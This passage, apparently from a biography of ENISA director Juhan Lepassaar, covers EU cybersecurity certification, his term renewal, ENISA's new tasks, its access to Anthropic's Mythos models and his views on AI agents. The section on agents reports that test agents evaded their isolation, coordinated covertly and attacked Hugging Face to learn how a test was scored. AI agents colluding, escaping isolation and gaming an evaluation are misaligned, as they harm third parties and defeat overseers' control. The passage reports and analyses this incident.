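Certification was the largest new task in the Cybersecurity Act, and it produced the least during the first term. The Commission adopted the first scheme, EUCC, on 31 January 2024, more than four and a half years after the Act took effect. EUCC covers products such as chips, smart cards and the hardware and software that protect networks. It replaces the certificates issued under SOG-IS, so it was expected to be easier than the other schemes. Companies could not obtain EUCC certificates until February 2025, after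 Lepassaar's first term had ended.

ENISA was responsible for only part of the delay. The Commission asked it for a draft in July 2019, and the agency finished one in 2021 after consulting the public. The remaining time, well over two years, was spent mostly on the national authorities' opinion, the Commission's legal drafting and the member states' vote. ENISA could perhaps have written its draft faster, but that would not have shortened the delay much.

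The scheme for cloud services, EUCS, did worse. The Commission requested it in 2019, and ENISA published a first draft in December 2020. The dispute that followed was about foreign law and competition more than technical security. France wanted to reserve the highest level of certificate for providers not subject to foreign law, because American law, for example, can oblige a US company to hand over data it stores in Europe. The Netherlands and several other countries objected that this would shut out the American companies that dominate the market, leaving customers with less choice and higher prices.

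A provider with excellent security can still receive a court order from another government, so a customer with sensitive data has good reason to care who owns the provider. But a rule about a company's nationality is a matter of trade and foreign policy, and a technical annex drafted by an expert group is a strange place to settle it. Further guidance from the Commission on sovereignty delayed the talks again before the summer of 2024. In September an ENISA spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the incoming Commission would probably inherit the question, which in effect meant that the agency could not finish the scheme until others had settled the politics.

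That answer is mostly fair, although the law gave ENISA more freedom than it used. The agency is not bound by the national authorities' opinion and does not have to wait for one, so Lepassaar could have submitted a cloud scheme and left the Commission to deal with the dispute. But the same governments would then have voted on whether to adopt it. Submitting the scheme might have led to an earlier decision, or to an earlier failure that damaged ENISA's relations with the authorities it depends on.

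Commission President Ursula von der Leyen instructed the commissioner due to take over the portfolio in late 2024 to improve the way the EU adopts certification schemes. Lawmakers have since amended the Act so that Parliament and the Council can ask for information about a draft scheme every three months. They previously had no such right, even when a draft raised political questions, as the cloud scheme did.

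### The renewal in 2024

Article 36 of the Cybersecurity Act sets out how a director can stay for a second term. Before the first five years end, the Commission assesses the director's performance and ENISA's future tasks. It may then propose an extension, which the board can grant once, for five years, by a two-thirds majority. The board must inform Parliament, which may invite the director to answer questions in the three months before the extension begins. The board cannot extend a director's term or dismiss a director unless the Commission proposes it.

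The Commission proposed extending Lepassaar's term on 13 March 2024. The board approved the extension by secret ballot eight days later, with 26 votes in favour, none against and one abstention. Britain's departure from the EU had reduced the board to 29 votes, but the threshold for approval was still 20. The new term began on 16 October 2024. It is unclear whether Parliament invited him to a second hearing.

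This result is strong evidence that national cybersecurity authorities were satisfied with him. They were the main beneficiaries of the Support Action, and many of them had helped shape or slow the certification schemes, so they had little reason to blame him for the delay. Companies that had waited five years for a cloud certificate had no vote. At its twentieth anniversary celebration, ENISA quoted Lepassaar thanking the board for "an expression of confidence in all ENISA staff".

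He cannot serve a third term under the present rules. The Act allows only one extension and bars a director whose term has been extended from competing for the post again, so he would have to leave in October 2029. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Act with a new regulation, and Parliament and the Council could in principle change the limit when they negotiate it.

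## Second term and public views on AI, 2024–2026

Lepassaar began his second term in October 2024, and ENISA's new structure, with eight operational units, took effect in January 2025. According to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the agency reorganised to carry out its revised strategy, the Cybersecurity Act and several newer laws. These include the revised NIS Directive, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, and the Cyber Solidarity Act on mutual help during attacks. The list of operational tasks that EU legislation gives ENISA takes up more than forty pages of its programme for 2026–2028 (ENISA, 2026).

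### Recording software flaws

Many of the new tasks concern vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let attackers in. In 2025 ENISA launched the European Vulnerability Database, which the revised NIS Directive requires. The database lists known vulnerabilities in digital products and services, whether attackers are already using them, and what users can do about them.

In the same year ENISA became a "root" in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the American non-profit MITRE started in 1999. CVE gives each publicly known flaw its own number, so that everyone knows which one is meant. A root oversees organisations that assign these numbers, and ENISA is now the programme's central contact for EU and national authorities and for the EU's network of incident response teams.

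The Cyber Resilience Act also gives ENISA the more sensitive task of building a single platform where manufacturers must report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The reporting requirement applies from 11 September 2026, and the Management Board expected the platform to launch before then. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of finding out, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

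Unlike the public database, the platform will hold details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anyone who broke into it would learn working ways to break into other people's systems. The board seems to have had such risks in mind when it told ENISA to prioritize the plan for improving its own security "in view of the new responsibilities".

ENISA also took over the EU Cybersecurity Reserve under a 2025 agreement with the Commission. The reserve consists of private security companies that ENISA contracts in advance to help critical sectors and EU bodies. It succeeds the Support Action, which the agency had run since 2022, so Lepassaar's staff already had experience buying such services. The Commission has asked ENISA for a scheme to certify these companies, which should make it easier to choose trustworthy ones.

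The agency also sent the Commission a draft certification scheme for 5G network equipment and supported work on another for the EU's digital identity wallet. In its assessment of 2025, the board mentioned both but not the cloud scheme.

Lepassaar's agency, ENISA, also chaired the EU Agencies Network for a year from 1 March 2025. The network's 52 agencies and joint undertakings share services and take common positions on how they are run. As chair, ENISA organised 14 meetings with 936 participants in total and pressed the other agencies to improve their cybersecurity.

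### Budget and staff

ENISA committed €26.7 million in 2025, or 99.96% of its annual budget. It also signed agreements worth €28.1 million with the Commission's department for communications networks to carry out specific tasks, such as running the reserve. The two sums are not directly comparable because the agreements may run for several years, but they show that much of ENISA's growth depends on Commission money provided for purposes the Commission has chosen.

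ENISA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) provides for 83 permanent posts, the same number as the year before. Contract staff and experts on loan from national governments bring the total to more than a hundred people. In 2025, 21 people joined, some to work on the new agreements. Staff turnover rose from 4.49% to 6.42%, and the board wants it below 5%.

The agency cut late payments from over 5% to 0.97%. Its internal checks also found 21 departures from the rules, four of them significant. ENISA rated only one as high risk: it had spent money on a conference in an unnamed country in the EU's eastern neighbourhood without an explicit financing decision. Managers had approved the exception beforehand to support that country's security. The board accepted this, although the rules on working with non-EU countries are supposed to control such decisions.

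The board praised Lepassaar and his staff for "excellent overall performance". It congratulated or commended the agency in ten of its assessment's 24 points and acknowledged or welcomed its work in others, so its requests are more informative than its praise. Besides its points on turnover and security, the board asked ENISA to do more under the Cyber Resilience Act, especially on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and many companies build into their products.

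### The proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to repeal the 2019 Act and replace it with a new regulation, which its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) calls the Cybersecurity Act 2. The regulation would cover ENISA, certification and the security of supply chains for information and communications technology. A separate directive would simplify the revised NIS Directive and align it with the new regulation.

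The main addition concerns supply chains. The 2019 Act lets a laboratory test whether a product is secure, but it does not address whether the supplier's home government could force the company to misuse its access. Member states have so far handled that question for 5G networks through a shared set of recommended safeguards, which grew out of the policy Lepassaar worked on under Ansip. The impact assessment includes a table on falling imports from China between 2020 and 2024, which suggests that the Commission has Chinese suppliers in mind.

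The Commission compared three versions of a new mandate for ENISA and estimated the staff and costs of each. It also estimated how much fees could contribute to the cost of maintaining certification schemes. Fees would make the schemes less dependent on the EU budget but would raise the price of certification, which small companies already find hard to afford.

The existing rules on the Executive Director's powers and term apply until Parliament and the Council adopt a replacement. The 2019 Act took nineteen months from proposal to signature. At the same pace, its successor would be signed in August 2027, and Lepassaar would have about two years left to implement it.

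### How ENISA got access to Mythos

Mythos is a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. The models are exceptionally good at finding software flaws and can also write code to exploit them, so Anthropic released them only to selected companies and organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. The Dutch news report *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*, from Tweakers, dates the release of Mythos 5 to April 2026, while AFP says that approved partners have had it since June. The April date probably belongs to an earlier version.

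European officials feared that attackers could use such a model against important computer systems, and the Commission negotiated with Anthropic for access. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, making it the first EU agency to get the model. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said Anthropic had told the Commission of the plan over the weekend.

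The offer did not yet give ENISA access to the model. According to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure once Europeans had access to it. A source at ENISA said access "has not yet been confirmed". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the "potential future access" and warned that other companies would soon release equally powerful models.

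On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Tweakers noted that European organisations could not use Mythos 5 during the ban. ENISA had to wait another two months after the ban ended, and nobody has publicly explained why.

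The security talks may have taken that long. The Commission's position also strengthened over the summer, because on 2 August it was due to gain full powers to enforce the EU's AI Act, including the power to demand access to models. There is no sign that it used these powers against Anthropic or threatened to.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. But it still had no access to the newer version of Mythos, 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

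There is little reason to credit Lepassaar with obtaining access to the model, since the Commission received the offer, talked to Anthropic and announced the result. AFP and Agence Europe quoted the Commission's spokesman, not Lepassaar. As Executive Director, Lepassaar is responsible for the tests and for keeping the model safe at ENISA, and his staff presumably advised on the security arrangements.

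The episode is also relevant to the dispute over foreign law that held up ENISA's cloud scheme. For almost three weeks, a decision in Washington kept European organisations from using a tool they wanted for their defence. A European ownership rule would not have helped, because no European company was offering ENISA an equivalent.

### Lepassaar on AI agents

Lepassaar's foreword to ENISA's annual report, dated June 2026, does not mention AI, which is not surprising in a review of 2025. By the autumn, though, journalists were already asking him whether AI systems had begun to act on their own.

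Lepassaar gave his views on AI in an interview with ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026) summarised the interview in English on 1 October. AI systems had reportedly broken into companies and, in one case, Australian government databases. The week before, AI researchers and company executives had warned at the United Nations that AI could escape human control and seriously threaten humanity.

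Lepassaar said that this did not accurately describe how AI agents work. He explained that an agent is a program that uses a large language model in repeated cycles, planning, analysing the result and adjusting its actions until it reaches its goal. It is not conscious and does not act independently, because people set its objectives and limits. Problems arise when people give it too much freedom, design it badly or fail to consider what its tools can do. In his view, the loopholes that agents exploit are instructions that people have made too flexible.

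The English headline has "exploits" where the Estonian one has *kasutab* ("uses"). The Estonian wording suits his argument better because "exploits" suggests the kind of intention he was denying.

His description of the mechanism is sound, but it addresses only part of the warning. A program does not have to be conscious to get out of control. Even if an agent does not choose its final goal, it can be independent in how it pursues that goal, deciding on hundreds of steps without anyone approving them. Companies build agents so that people do not have to approve each step, and the danger is that nobody notices the harmful ones in time.

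One of the break-ins behind the interview was presumably the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

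Some of this supports Lepassaar. People designed the test, the isolation failed, and the agents were apparently still pursuing the goal of doing well in it. But "too flexible instructions" poorly describes what happened. The agents got around the isolation, and no one had told them to attack another company. If hundreds of agents can work together in ways their developer did not foresee, the people at the UN had reason to worry, whether or not people call the agents independent.

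His account has the practical advantage of leaving people responsible. A company cannot excuse a break-in by saying that its AI went rogue, and it can address the cause by giving agents fewer permissions and testing them more carefully. This is ordinary security advice that ENISA is well placed to give. The advice works less well if developers cannot predict what their agents will do, and Lepassaar himself listed a failure to consider the tools' abilities among the causes.

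Five weeks earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology and security, had told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the loss of human control was the most serious security threat from AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor*. She wanted permanent safeguards and continued monitoring of models after their release. Her position is compatible with Lepassaar's, since giving an agent too much freedom is one way of losing control of it, but he treated loss of control mostly as a misunderstanding of the technology.

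Lepassaar's views were closer to those of some experts at home. In ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026), Bogdanov, who heads the information security institute at the Estonian company Cybernetica, called talk of AI breaking into systems by itself a smokescreen. He thought it served stock-market interests and hid more mundane cyber and economic risks. The English summary of Lepassaar's interview was published three days later. Lepassaar also preferred to talk about ordinary risks, but the summary contains no such accusation about motives.

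### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In the interview, Lepassaar said that experts compare AI's present abilities to those of a hacker given a powerful boost. Models trained on large amounts of open-source code are very effective at finding flaws and fairly good at exploiting them, but fixing the flaws often takes longer and needs more human work. He added that criminals increasingly use AI to look for weaknesses that let them steal data or disrupt services.

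Fixing a software flaw is slow because a developer has to understand it, change the code without breaking anything else and test the result. Every customer then has to install the update, and a hospital or power company may not be able to stop its systems to do so. Until every machine is updated, an attacker can get in through any one that is not.

ENISA's own findings are similar. In September, Pogorelec's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) reported that the agency had found growing misuse of AI systems, alongside older threats such as ransomware and phishing. ENISA's November report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU said that AI is "industrialising" cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, but also creates opportunities for better defence, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for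 exploitation* (2026).

Mythos could be one of those opportunities, if defenders use it to find flaws before attackers do. But ENISA does not maintain the software that Europeans rely on, so it can only warn a manufacturer or volunteer developer about a flaw and wait for them to fix it. Faster discovery may therefore leave the agency with more unfixed flaws to keep secret.
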